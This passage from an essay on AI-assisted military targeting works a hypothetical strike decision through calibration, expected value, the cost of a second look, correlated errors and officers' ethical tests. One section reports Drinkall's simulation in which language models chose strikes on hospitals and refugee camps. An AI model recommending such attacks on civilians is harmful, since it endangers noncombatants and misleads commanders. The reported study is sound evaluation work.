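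A short run of past successes is weak evidence, because a system that errs one time in ten will get ten cases in a row right about a third of the time. The value of the record also depends on how the past answers were checked. A strike may destroy the evidence of what a building held, and nobody might ever inspect the buildings the force spared. If the force counted a label as correct whenever an officer approved it, the record shows how often officers agreed with the system but provides very little evidence of what the buildings held.

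The same test applies to people who distrust the system. A failure in a desert exercise three years ago, with an older model and a different camera, is weak evidence against it today. The brigadier also shouldn't hold the system to a standard that the available analysts would fail. He or she doesn't know either error rate, but if the analysts mislabel one building in five and the system mislabels one in ten similar buildings, preferring the analysts because they can talk about their reasons would lead to more mistaken strikes.

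### What to ask for in place of reasons

Calibration is how well confidence scores match the share of answers that prove right. If a system is well calibrated, about 90 in every 100 answers scored at 90% are correct. The brigadier needs to know whether this holds in conditions like the present ones, because an overall average can hide poor calibration in some conditions. Suppose a force checks 1,000 answers that all scored 90%. Of these, 800 concern vehicles in open country, and 760 are right. The other 200 concern buildings in towns, and 140 are right. In total, 900 of the 1,000 are right, so the system looks perfectly calibrated, yet it was wrong about 30% of the buildings. The effect of that error rate on the choice among the four options has to be calculated.

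Provenance means where the data came from, how old they are and who last checked them. A label may seem to have three sources when two of them were copied from the third. The brigadier should ask whether the sources are independent, and whether a person has looked at this building since the system first listed it.

The developers and earlier users should also be able to list known failures, such as confusing lorry parks with depots or performing badly in dust. If the list includes workshops, the brigadier has good reason to distrust the label. A list without workshops is only weak grounds for trusting it, because the ICRC warns that machine-learning systems can fail in ways that testers could not have anticipated. An enemy may also feed a system false inputs without its operators noticing.

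It also helps to ask what evidence would change the answer. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, describes testing a stated reason by changing the supposedly decisive factor and seeing whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies it should. If the stated reason for the system's label is night deliveries, an analyst could remove them from the input and run the system again. A score that stays at 90% would show that the deliveries were not decisive, despite the stated reason. If the score drops to 40%, the brigadier would learn that the case depends on lorries, which are only a proxy for rockets. The result also helps the drone's crew decide what to film.

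The brigadier can also ask which alternatives the system evaluated. A system that gave "workshop" as its second label, at 9%, would have evaluated that possibility, whereas one with no category for workshops would have had to choose among military labels. The brigadier can ask the same about courses of action. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, propose using AI as an "option-generator", which leaves the decision to people. A system built that way might have shown the brigadier a night attack and a drone flight alongside the immediate strike.

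Most of these questions are hard to answer in a busy headquarters. The force can establish a system's calibration and known failures before putting it into service, and give every commander a one-page summary. Provenance and alternatives depend on the case, but a prepared analyst could report on both while the drone is in the air.

### The contact in the periscope

HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) illustrates how a partial explanation might help. A submarine's periscope picks up three vessels. The software labels two of them civilian but cannot confidently classify the third. Its highest score for that vessel is 28% for a training ship, which would suggest it is civilian, followed by 20% for a patrol boat, which would be military. It displays a warning to the officer that a mistake either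 way could endanger the submarine or harm civilians.

The officer then opens a pair of heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that contributed most to each label. The method behind them hides random parts of the image and records how the scores change, so it needs no access to the model's workings. The boat's rigging accounts for much of the civilian score, and something at the bow accounts for the military one. The officer zooms in on the bow, recognises a whaling harpoon, concludes that this is a fishing boat and dives to avoid a collision.

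The heatmap showed the officer where to look, but the officer had to recognise the harpoon to identify the boat. This help is modest, though it could save lives. The example is an invented scenario built around an image the authors picked, and HENSOLDT makes military sensors, so it illustrates the idea without testing it. A heatmap also shows which parts of a picture mattered but not why they did. Wood describes a less encouraging case from Cynthia Rudin's work, in which two heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog were almost identical, although one supposedly showed the evidence that the animal was a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it was a flute.

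The low scores also helped the officer. If the software had scored the whaler at 90% as a patrol boat, no warning would have appeared. The brigadier's screen shows that sort of score. A heatmap would probably not help the brigadier much, because the roof hides whatever is inside. It might highlight a loading bay, but a rocket store and a workshop could both have one.

### A test of language models choosing targets

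Software that proposes whole courses of action needs a different test, because a proposal can be unlawful even if it identifies every building correctly. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested three general-purpose language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. In each simulated air conflict, one model played all six invented countries for 14 turns, choosing three actions per country per turn from a menu of 30. Fifteen of those actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power facilities, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Each model ran 10 simulations in each of three regional settings.

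All three models chose civilian targets in some simulations, LLaMA 3.1 in about two-thirds, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in about a sixth. They averaged 3.47, 1.50 and 0.90 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, respectively. Every model struck dual-use targets, which can be lawful, much more often, roughly 15 to 17 times per simulation. Drinkall estimated the civilian casualties expected from striking each civilian and dual-use target, based on past attacks. The average expected casualties per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

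These numbers do not measure how often a model would recommend an unlawful target to a commander. Drinkall acknowledges that the menu may have encouraged aggression, since half its options were strikes. Each simulation also involved about 250 choices (six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns), so even LLaMA 3.1 picked a civilian target less than 2% of the time. No human players faced the same menu, so it is unclear whether officers would have done better. Still, a commander would want to know that a model had ever chosen to strike a hospital or a refugee camp, because neither is a borderline choice.

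Drinkall also describes a test by Mavi and colleagues (2025), who gave models openly unlawful targeting orders and checked whether they refused. Drinkall considers such refusals useful but insufficient, because many decisions in war are less clear-cut and harmful tendencies may emerge only over several turns. Drinkall's models wrote out their reasoning, but the study scored only their actions and left the reasoning for later. Young's 2026 tests, which used newer models and did not involve targets, suggest that this reasoning might not show why a model chose a hospital as a target.

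GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 are all old models by late 2026, and their scores cannot be carried over to their successors. But they differed from one another in identical scenarios, which is a warning that an update could change how a system performs. If a contractor replaces the model behind the brigadier's screen, the force will have to test the system again before anyone can rely on its old record, even though the screen may look the same.

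## Comparing the four options with numbers

Whether a system is right often enough depends on how much harm its mistakes would do. An officer might accept a one-in-ten chance of error if a mistake would destroy an empty shed, but not if it would kill a room full of mechanics. Expected value takes into account both the chance of an error and the harm it would do. An officer can calculate an option's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. The total is the average value the option would produce if the same situation came up many times.

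### The break-even probability

*Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, by three US Air Force officers (DeWees, Umphres and Tung, 2021), divides a choice into four steps: list the alternatives, define the possible results of each, estimate how likely each result is, and decide how much each is worth. Its example is a pilot hunting an air-defence missile. She is more likely to destroy it if she attacks from close range than from a distance, but she is also more likely to die. She cannot compare the two approaches until she has decided how much the missile matters relative to her own life and the lives of bystanders. The officers don't expect pilots to do these calculations in the cockpit, but a commander with a staff has more time.

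In the brigadier's case, we assume that the building is either a rocket store or a workshop. The values are invented, with declining set at zero. Destroying a rocket store gains 10. Hitting the workshop loses 60 by day, when it is full, and 10 at night, when it is nearly empty. The units are arbitrary, so multiplying every value by the same positive number would not change the ranking of the options.

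Let p be the probability that the building is a store, G the gain from hitting a store and L the loss from hitting a workshop. The expected value of striking now is pG − (1 − p)L, which is zero at the break-even probability p* = L/(L + G). Below p*, declining is better than striking. By day p* is 60/70, or 0.857, and at night it is 10/20, or 0.5. A daytime strike is therefore better than declining only if the building is more than six times as likely to be a store as a workshop.

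The brigadier's screen would look the same whether the true probability was 90% or 80%. At 90%, the odds are nine to one, which is enough, and striking now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = +3. But if buildings with such scores are stores only 80% of the time, the odds are four to one and striking now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4.

### What a second look is worth

The value of information is how much looking further first is expected to improve a decision's outcome. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines it as the expected gain to an idealised decision-maker who adds one signal to what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) points out that this value can never be negative for such a person, because they can ignore a useless signal. The brigadier's drone takes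 40 minutes, though, so the expected loss from waiting has to be subtracted. There would be no point in sending the drone if the brigadier meant to strike regardless of what it filmed, because the footage could not change the decision.

Suppose the drone's crew correctly identifies buildings of either kind nine times in ten, and there is a 0.15 probability that the opportunity to strike disappears before the crew reports. If the 90% score is accurate, 1,000 buildings like this one would include 900 stores and 100 workshops. The crew would report "store" for 810 of the stores and 10 of the workshops. Striking those 820 buildings gains 8,100 and loses 600, a net 7,500, or 7.5 for each of the original 1,000. The crew would report "workshop" for 90 stores and 90 workshops. Each of those buildings has a 50% chance of being a store, well below the daytime break-even, so the brigadier declines and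 gains and loses nothing. Multiplying 7.5 by 0.85, the probability that the opportunity remains, gives about +6.4.

A night strike is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. The probability that the opportunity will last until then is 0.5, so waiting for night is worth 0.5 × 8 = +4.

| Option | If 90% of such buildings are stores | If 80% are stores |
|---|---|---|
| Strike now | +3 | −4 |
| Look further, then strike if the drone confirms | +6.4 | +5.1 |
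| Delay until night | +4 | +3 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

At 90%, sending the drone is worth 3.4 more than striking now and 2.4 more than waiting for night, the next best option. Across the 1,000 buildings, sending the drone would mean destroying about 690 of the 900 stores instead of all of them, and hitting eight or nine workshops instead of 100. Whether the brigadier should give up that many real targets to avoid most of the mistakes depends on the values assigned to the outcomes.

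At 90%, looking still beats striking now if some of the assumptions change considerably. Striking now is better only if the chance of losing the target during the drone's flight exceeds 0.6, because 7.5 × 0.4 is 3. Looking would still be the best option if the crew were right only three times in four. The table also assumes the opportunity is equally likely to disappear whatever the building is, as it would be if a more urgent mission took the aircraft. If only real rockets can slip away, looking falls to 6.3 and delay to 3.5, but the order of the options stays the same.

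### A second look that repeats the first mistake

All of this assumes that the crew's errors are independent of the system's. Suppose the crew instead checks the building against the old database entry that produced the label, sees a roof that could belong to any kind of building, and reports "store". Such a crew will confirm the label every time. An officer who starts from 80% and believes the crew is right nine times in ten will calculate 0.72/(0.72 + 0.02) and conclude that the building is 97% likely to be a store. The true figure is still 80%, because the crew would have reported "store" whatever the building was. The officer expects the plan to be worth +5.1, but it amounts to striking every such building after a wait, which is worth −4 × 0.85, or −3.4. That is slightly better than an immediate strike only because the target sometimes gets away.

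Amin and colleagues study this error, called correlation neglect, in which people treat an AI recommendation as independent of their own information when both draw on the same evidence. They measure the overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If a label rests on ten pieces of evidence and the analyst has seen seven of them, the overlap is 0.7. In their model, people who make this mistake still benefit from AI advice when the overlap is low. At intermediate levels, a weak AI leaves them worse off than having no AI. At high levels, having a person decide with AI assistance is never the best arrangement, even if the AI is very good. The model concerns estimates of a quantity, such as a temperature, so it supports a general caution but gives no threshold for targeting.

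One of their medical examples shows how much independence matters. A disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one alone means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If both flag the patient independently, the chance rises to 83.1%. If the AI copied the doctor's reading, the chance stays at 6.5%.

An officer short of time can get a second opinion from another AI model in seconds, but language models often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models on about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on fewer than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so by a standard formula, 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), the panel is worth about 2.2 independent judges. *The Oracle's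 Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. By the same formula, those three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. These tests used text, but image models with different sensors might share fewer errors. Still, the drone's new pictures are a safer check, provided the crew films the building before anyone tells them how the system classified it.

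Advice can also do harm by making a second look seem unnecessary. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models a person who receives AI advice and then decides how much more information to pay for. The person reasons perfectly and knows how reliable the advice is. If only two states of the world are possible, the advice never lowers the average quality of the final decision. With three states it can, because the advice may make the person confident enough to stop looking when they would otherwise have found something that changed their mind. As the advice becomes more informative, the quality of decisions can even fall before it rises.

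Chen and colleagues' measure of quality excludes the time and effort of gathering information. This suits the brigadier's case, because the people in the building don't benefit when an analyst saves time. The case also has a third possible state, in which the building holds both rockets and mechanics. A brigadier who is confident that there are rockets inside might decide not to send the drone that would have shown the mechanics.

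### When nobody knows the probability

The brigadier has no record from which to estimate p, and may have little idea whether 90% means 90%, 80% or 60%. With the other assumptions unchanged, looking further is the best option for any probability between 40% and about 96%. The brigadier should decline below that range and strike now above it. The brigadier can therefore choose to look further without trusting the score, as long as he or she believes the true probability lies within this wide range. Past airstrikes give some reason not to put it at the top. A Just Security essay on ambiguity in targeting cites an investigation of more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq in 2016 and 2017, which found that one in five had killed civilians, in many cases apparently because of flawed or outdated intelligence.

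Sometimes an officer cannot estimate even a range for a probability. Decision theorists have proposed rules that use no probabilities. Under a worst-case rule, also called maximin, the officer picks the option whose worst result is least bad. Under a regret rule, the officer compares each option with the best choice for each possible truth, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. To apply these rules here, we treat the crew's error rate and the chances of losing the target as known, and only what the building is as unknown.

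| Option | If it is a store | If it is a workshop | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike now | +10 | −60 | 60 |
| Look further | +7.65 | −5.1 | 5.1 |
| Delay until night | +5 | −5 | 5 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The worst-case rule selects declining because it is the only option that can never score below zero. That is true only because the scale uses declining as its zero point. We could equally score destroying real rockets as 0 and leaving them in enemy hands as −10. Every difference between the options would stay the same, but the worst result of declining would now be −10, and the rule would select delay. Unless there is a good reason to prefer one starting point, a rule is a poor guide if its result can change while the facts and the comparisons stay the same.

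Regret depends only on differences, so it does not have this defect. By this measure, delay beats looking by a tenth of a point, but raising the night-time loss from 10 to 11 would reverse the order, so the two are effectively tied. Striking now is clearly worse than both.

Both rules ignore evidence about probability, so they would give the same answer for a building that ten witnesses had seen filled with rockets as for one that somebody had picked from a map. An officer who knows nothing about the probability may have to accept that, but officers usually know something, and estimating a rough range generally makes better use of what they know.

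### Who sets the values

DeWees and colleagues would let machines, with some human input, list the alternatives, define the results and estimate the probabilities, but would leave the values entirely to people. They suggest using concrete comparisons to work out those values. A commander might give destroying an enemy aircraft carrier 1,000 points and losing a fighter jet −500. She should then be indifferent between sinking one carrier with no losses and sinking two but losing two jets. If she isn't, the points don't reflect what she values and she should change them.

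Their division of labour has weaknesses on both sides. They consider machines "hands-down better suited" to estimating probabilities, which may be true of a well-tested system, but the brigadier's system has no known record. They would also let a commander fix the values in advance so that a system could act at machine speed, but values fixed in the morning cannot account for a refugee convoy that stops beside the workshop at noon.

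Competent people also probably wouldn't choose similar values. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) tested how reliably people apply the rule of proportionality. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, they surveyed 289 academic experts from 11 countries, 234 military officers, and non-experts. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later philosophical discussion of the results, reports that the experts could not reasonably converge on how many civilians an attack on a legitimate target may kill as a side effect, and concludes that such experts may have little practical guidance to offer. The survey covered side effects, not mistaken targets, but an officer who asked five specialists for the value of L would probably get five different figures.

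How much that matters depends on the case. If the 90% is accurate and only the loss from hitting the workshop by day changes, looking further remains the best option for any loss between about 24 and 339. An officer who put the loss at 30 would have a break-even probability of 75% for a daytime strike, and a colleague who put it at 300 would have one of 97%, but both would send the drone. If no drone were available, their disagreement would decide whether people died, and no calculation could resolve it.

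### Weights drawn from a simulation

Software could also supply the weights. In *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025) propose a way to do this when testing military AI, because a simulator can run far more situations than commanders could judge one at a time. Before the run, people would approve a measure for each ethical attribute. During the run, the software would weight the attributes according to how much their scores varied. Afterwards, people would choose among a few resulting courses of action. The proposal assumes that the attributes can already be measured.

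In the worked example, an autonomous weapon faces an enemy armoured column. The example compares two scenarios, one in which protecting friendly troops is the more prominent concern and one that is ethically more complex. The average scores for force protection and proportionality are 15 and 4 in the first scenario, and 8 and 10 in the second. For each attribute, the method calculates the variance of the scores in each scenario, then divides each variance by the sum of the two to get its share. It gives more weight to the attribute whose shares have the higher entropy, meaning they are more even. The weights are 0.54 for force protection and 0.46 for proportionality, so the first scenario has the higher weighted score, 9.94 to 8.92.

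Another version starts from shares that a human expert supplied and gives more weight to the attribute on which the simulation differs more from the expert. Proportionality now receives a weight of 0.93, and the ranking reverses, with the second scenario ahead by 9.86 to 4.77. Akay and colleagues take this as a sign that including human judgment is important.

The reversal shows how much depends on the choice of formula, but neither formula measures importance well. The paper's premise is that an attribute should count for less if its variance is similar across the courses of action. But entropy is greatest when the shares are equal, so the first version gives such an attribute the most weight. In the version with a human expert, an attribute on which the expert and the simulation agree exactly gets no weight, however much the expert cares about it.

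The treatment of casualties is more worrying. Akay and colleagues argue that if casualties stay high in every scenario, they contribute less to the decision and should have less weight. That makes some sense for a choice among three strikes that would each kill about 30 people, because the deaths do not help to tell the strikes apart. But the brigadier can also decline, and the 30 deaths may be the main reason to do so. Akay and colleagues anticipate part of this objection by assuming that the decision-maker has already built each attribute's importance into the range of its scores. In that case, a person has already set the values, and the variance can only distort them.

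### Whether deaths and military advantage can share a scale

Some critics object to comparing the options with numbers at all, whoever sets the values. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, warns against reducing proportionality to arithmetic and traces the habit of quantifying war to Vietnam, where the US military's Hamlet Evaluation System scored how far the government controlled each area. The scores relied on subjective inputs and manipulated data, and failed to reflect what was happening on the ground. The term "McNamara fallacy", named after the US defense secretary of the time, comes from that war and means relying on what one can measure and disregarding what one can't.

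Dorsey writes that models of civilian harm often omit secondary explosions and long-term effects. The brigadier's table omits them too. A hit on a real store scores +10, although exploding rockets could kill the neighbours. Dorsey also argues that a cost-benefit framing treats the protection of civilians as something to trade away, when the duty to take precautions comes first and proportionality is a final safeguard for harm that remains. An officer who begins by comparing totals may never ask whether they could avoid the harm altogether.

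The usual reply is that officers who don't state their weights still use them. An officer might refuse to put a number on anyone's death, yet be willing to strike the building by day at 90% and not at 80%. Those two choices are consistent only if hitting the workshop is between four and nine times as bad as destroying a store is good. Because the officer hasn't written that trade-off down, nobody else can examine it. DeWees and colleagues want commanders to document such judgments so that responsibility for a trade-off can be traced to the person who made it.

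The reply works against anyone who hopes to avoid the trade-off by not stating it, but it doesn't show that the stated number will be a good one or that a headquarters will remember what the number leaves out. The inferred ratio may also not be the officer's reason, because an officer may refuse at 80% out of a sense of duty that the scale doesn't measure. Officers use numbers most safely when they vary them freely to find out which assumption the decision depends on. The danger is greatest when someone who hasn't seen the assumptions receives a single total and treats it as an authorisation.

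### Why a positive total does not make a strike lawful

In the table, striking now is worth +3 if the score is accurate, but the strike would very probably still be unlawful while the drone is available. Waiting for night and then bombing without a check is worth +4 and has the same legal problem. The law rules out some options before any comparison begins, however high their totals.

Without that limit, the formula would permit some appalling strikes. If a superior valued the rockets at 1,000 instead of 10, the daytime break-even would fall from 86% to under 6%, and the brigadier could bomb a building that was almost certainly a workshop. At night, with the original values, the brigadier could bomb any building even slightly more likely to be a store than a workshop.

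This is an extreme form of the variable standard of certainty in Schmitt and Schauss's *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019). In a 2012 seminar, Haque and Al-Hakim described Haque's stricter standard as a minimum level of certainty that a soldier must reach before using deadly force. An officer could combine the two by striking only if the probability exceeds both the break-even figure and a fixed minimum.

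The effect of a minimum would depend heavily on how high it is. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque's later work, proposes a preponderance of the evidence, which ordinarily means more likely than not. That is no higher than the night-time break-even in the example, so it wouldn't rule out anything the formula allows. A minimum of 90% would rule out a night strike at 80%, even though that option scores +3 in the table.

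The ban on attacking civilian objects limits what an officer may choose, and it has to stay outside the calculation. Assigning an enormous loss to hitting a civilian object can't replace it. If the loss were infinite, the break-even probability would be 100%, and since some doubt nearly always remains, no attack on any building would be permissible. If the loss were very large but finite, a superior could outweigh it by declaring a large enough gain.

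## Ethical tests taught to officers, applied to the four options

Officers also learn to examine a decision with short lists of ethical questions, which need no numbers and consider rules, results and character separately. In the brigadier's case, sending the drone is the best option on nearly all of these questions. They help less if no drone is available and the brigadier must weigh the soldiers a strike would probably save against the mechanics it might kill.

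### Kem's ethical triangle

In *The Use of the "Ethical Triangle" in Military Ethical Decision Making*, Kem (2006) proposed a replacement for the procedure in the US Army's 1999 leadership manual. Under the old procedure, an officer defined the problem, learned the relevant rules, developed and evaluated courses of action, and chose the one that best represented the seven Army values, which included loyalty, duty and respect. The manual's writers thought these values rarely conflicted. Kem, who taught at the Army's Command and General Staff College, objected that a conflict between values is what makes a decision an ethical dilemma. Telling an officer to honour both loyalty and honesty gives little help when the two conflict.

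Kem's procedure has six steps:

1. Define the dilemma as a conflict between two things that are both right, such as truth and loyalty, the individual and the community, the short term and the long term, or justice and mercy.
2. Identify the possible courses of action, which at first are usually to do something or not to do it.
3. Test each course by principles, by consequences and by virtues.
4. Look for a further option, such as one that satisfies both sides, or making no decision.
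5. Choose the course that best represents Army values.
6. Carry it out.

The three tests in the third step form the triangle. The test of principles draws on Immanuel Kant. Officers ask which rules apply and whether they could accept everyone acting as they propose to act. The brigadier might consider a rule that lets any force bomb a building because of an unexplained score, even when a drone could check the building first. An enemy could use the same rule to bomb a garage in the brigadier's home town. The test of consequences draws on John Stuart Mill. Officers ask who gains and who loses, including from indirect effects.

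The test of virtues draws on Aristotle, who placed each virtue between an excess and a deficiency, as courage lies between rashness and cowardice. Kem suggests that officers ask what their mothers would think, or how the action would look on the front page of a newspaper. Finding the middle ground takes discretion, so Kem thinks this test can also bring the other two tests together.

The fourth step helps the brigadier most. A recommendation to strike tends to prompt a yes or a no, and the drone flight is the sort of third option Kem wants officers to look for. The fifth step improves less on the old procedure because it repeats the phrase Kem criticises there, although an officer now reaches it after three tests.

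Many officers may never have learned the triangle. In *Enhancing Ethical Decision-Making*, Blanding (2025) writes that he never saw units emphasise it in more than 32 years in the Army. He first encountered it in 2021, while teaching at the staff college he had attended in 2006 and 2007. The Army's current leadership doctrine has three short paragraphs on ethical reasoning, and only one mentions the three considerations, without naming the triangle. Blanding also argues that Army culture and the fear of removal from command push officers towards the rules and away from the other two tests. An officer who expects an investigation after any mistake has a strong incentive to ask only what the rules of engagement permit.

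### The Australian questions and the six lenses

Members of the Australian Defence Force work through four questions when they face an ethical decision. The Forge, an Australian Defence website for professional education, lists them:

1. Is this lawful, and what obligations and constraints does that create?
2. What is my intent, and is the objective good?
3. Is it aligned with Defence values?
4. Have I evaluated my thinking?

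The values are service, courage, respect, integrity and excellence. From time to time, members also ask a fifth question, about their character and their pattern of decisions.

The first question on the Australian list is about the law alone, whereas Kem groups legal rules with moral duties under principles. The fourth question has no counterpart in the triangle, and it is useful when a score comes without an explanation. The brigadier could ask whether the building would have looked suspicious without the label, or whether people have started treating 90% as a pass mark. The list has no separate question about consequences. The legal question covers expected harm to civilians through the law of proportionality, but an officer could answer all four questions sincerely and still have a poor idea of what the enemy would do with the rockets.

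The Defense Equal Opportunity Management Institute (DEOMI), a US Defense Department school, offers a longer procedure in its 2023 guidance, *Ethical Decision-Making Strategies*. The guidance adapts a framework from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics at Santa Clara University. Officers identify the ethical problem, investigate it, evaluate the options, plan, carry out the decision, and review it. While investigating, they ask which facts are known and unknown, whether they can learn more, and whether they know enough to decide. These questions lead the brigadier to consider the drone before applying any moral theory.

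To evaluate the options, officers use six "lenses":

- **Rights:** which option best respects the rights of everyone with a stake
- **Justice:** which gives people what they are due
- **Utilitarian:** which does the most good and the least harm
- **Common good:** which best serves the whole community
- **Virtue:** which lets them act as the sort of person they want to be
- **Care ethics:** which takes account of people's relationships, concerns and feelings

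Six lenses make it less likely that an officer will overlook something, but they also create more ways for the answers to conflict.

DEOMI's guidance also covers stress, which makes people more likely to react automatically than to deliberate. One remedy is to agree on a response in advance, in the form "If situation X occurs, perform action Y". The brigadier's staff could decide before an operation that if the system nominates a building without giving reasons and a drone can reach it, they will send the drone. Officers can also put their emotions into words, which may reduce their intensity, or imagine a day in the life of the local people.

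### The four options under the tests

The table applies Kem's three tests and the four Australian questions to the original case, in which the drone is available. "Delay" means attacking at night without a further check.

| Test | Strike now | Look further | Delay until night | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles | Fails: skips a feasible check | Passes | Fails: still skips the check | Passes |
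| Consequences | Good only if the score is accurate | Best on the example's figures | Fewer deaths if wrong, but the rockets may be gone | Kills nobody in the building, but leaves any rockets to the enemy |
| Virtues | Rash | Patient, and brave if troops face more risk | Humane, but may evade the main question | Restrained or timid, depending on the reason |
| Lawful? | Very probably not | Yes | Very probably not | Yes |
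| Good intent? | Yes, to destroy rockets | Yes, to find the truth | Yes, to spare the workers | Depends on the reason |
| Defence values? | Serves the troops, but shows the workers little respect | Fits all five | Shows some respect for the workers | Needs courage if superiors want a strike |
| Thinking evaluated? | No: the score is untested | Yes, if the footage could change the decision | No: nothing new learned | Only if the officer has considered what the rockets could do |

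Looking further does well in every row. Both kinds of strike have a good intent, but that doesn't make up for omitting the check.

The rows on virtue and intent assess the officer more than the option. One brigadier may decline because the evidence is poor, and another because a mistaken strike would end his own career. The second has behaved worse, but in both cases the building stands and any rockets inside it are just as dangerous. The fifth Australian question could reveal this kind of motive, because a habit of declining whenever there might be an inquiry shows up only over many decisions. A habit of approving everything scored at 90% or above also takes many decisions to show up.

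### Double effect and the risks soldiers should take

Luban (2011) explains in *Risk Taking and Force Protection* that the old doctrine of double effect wholly or partly excuses a person for the unintended bad effects of an otherwise permissible act, even if the person foresaw them. In war, it excuses soldiers for civilian deaths they foresee but do not intend when they attack a military objective, provided the attack is proportionate.

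If the drone films both rockets and mechanics, the doctrine applies to the mechanics' deaths as usual. It does much less to justify those deaths if the building is only a workshop, because they would not then be a side effect of a permissible attack.

The philosopher Michael Walzer thinks that not intending to harm civilians is too easy a test. Luban compares it to a mental game in which a soldier concentrates on the military target and then does exactly what the soldier was about to do anyway. Walzer requires soldiers to intend not to harm civilians, which means acting to protect them even when this puts the soldiers at some risk. His example is Frank Richards, a First World War soldier whose job was to throw grenades into French cellars where Germans might be hiding. Richards shouted a warning first in case there were civilians below, although any Germans inside could then have come out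 shooting. Walzer thinks this was no more than we expect of soldiers.

Like Richards's shout, the drone flight gives civilians a chance but also gives the enemy some time. Richards risked his own life, though, while the brigadier would risk the lives of soldiers within range of the rockets. Luban sees an advantage in letting headquarters set the rules in such cases, because soldiers under fire naturally put their own lives first, whereas an officer at headquarters is calmer and has no such personal stake.

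In 2005, the philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin ranked the safety of a state's own troops above that of foreign civilians outside the state's effective control. In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism* (2016), they argue that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, to whom the state owes a compelling reason for every danger. They also hold fighters who hide among civilians primarily responsible for civilian deaths.

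Walzer and Avishai Margalit had answered the 2005 ranking with a series of imagined cases. In each, Hezbollah fighters seize an Israeli kibbutz and the army has to retake it. The hostages are first Israelis, then American supporters of Israel, then American protesters against Israeli policy, and finally Lebanese villagers whom the fighters brought in as human shields. Walzer and Margalit think the army should accept the same risk in every case, because none of the differences between the hostages should matter. Their argument rests on the claim that commanders should weigh foreign civilians as if they were fellow citizens. *Three Problems with the "As-If" Thesis of Proportionality*, a law journal article, traces the continuing debate over that claim to Walzer and Margalit.

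The kibbutz cases make a good argument for treating civilians equally, but they don't establish how much risk soldiers must accept for any of them, which Luban treats as a separate question. According to McMahan, the dominant view in the just war tradition is that soldiers must accept greater risk to themselves up to a point, and its supporters disagree about where that point is. Walzer (2016), in *Response to Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin*, says only that soldiers must accept "some risk". Officers should look for ways to carry out the mission that would harm fewer civilians, then judge whether the added danger to their troops is acceptable. Walzer adds that Kasher and Yadlin are also committed to soldiers accepting some risk, because they accept proportionality, which sometimes rules out the attack that is safest for the soldiers.

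Their argument also supports the brigadier less than it may seem to. It concerns civilians who live beside real fighters, and here it is unclear whether there are any rockets in the building. If the building is an ordinary workshop, the mechanics inside are not human shields.

### Whether duties forbid a risk of wrongful killing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* raises a problem for anyone who believes in an absolute duty not to kill innocent people. They also need a way to judge acts that carry a very small risk of killing one. If the duty forbids every such risk, it rules out nearly all attacks and much ordinary driving. If it forbids only acts that are certain to kill an innocent person, it would permit the brigadier to bomb the building at almost any level of doubt. Most people who believe in such duties will want a rule between these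 two.

An officer could require a fixed threshold of certainty before striking, like Haque's minimum. A well-known objection is that such a threshold can permit each of two strikes but forbid a plan to carry out both, which seems odd. Suppose the threshold is 90% and each of two buildings is 92% likely to be a rocket store. The officer may strike either one. But if the probabilities are independent, the chance that both are stores is 0.92 × 0.92, or about 85%, so a plan to strike both would fail the threshold.

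Aboodi, Borer and Enoch defend thresholds in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* by treating the duty as owed to each person separately. Nobody in either building faces a greater chance of wrongful death because the officer also strikes the other. The people in both buildings have no additional right as a group that the officer could violate. This deals with the objection, but on this basis alone, striking a building with thirty mechanics would require no stronger evidence than striking one with a single watchman. The number of people therefore has to matter for some other reason.

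Lazar's *In dubious battle* compares a threshold, like the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, with an attempt to build moral duties into decision theory, and argues that the threshold cannot be made to work. The second approach could give a wrongful killing more weight than an equally harmful death that nobody caused, and would multiply that weight by the probability of a wrongful killing. This avoids a sharp cut-off, where 89.9% and 90.1% lead to opposite answers, but it brings back the danger that a large enough military gain could outweigh any duty.

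### When a strike may save soldiers and kill workers

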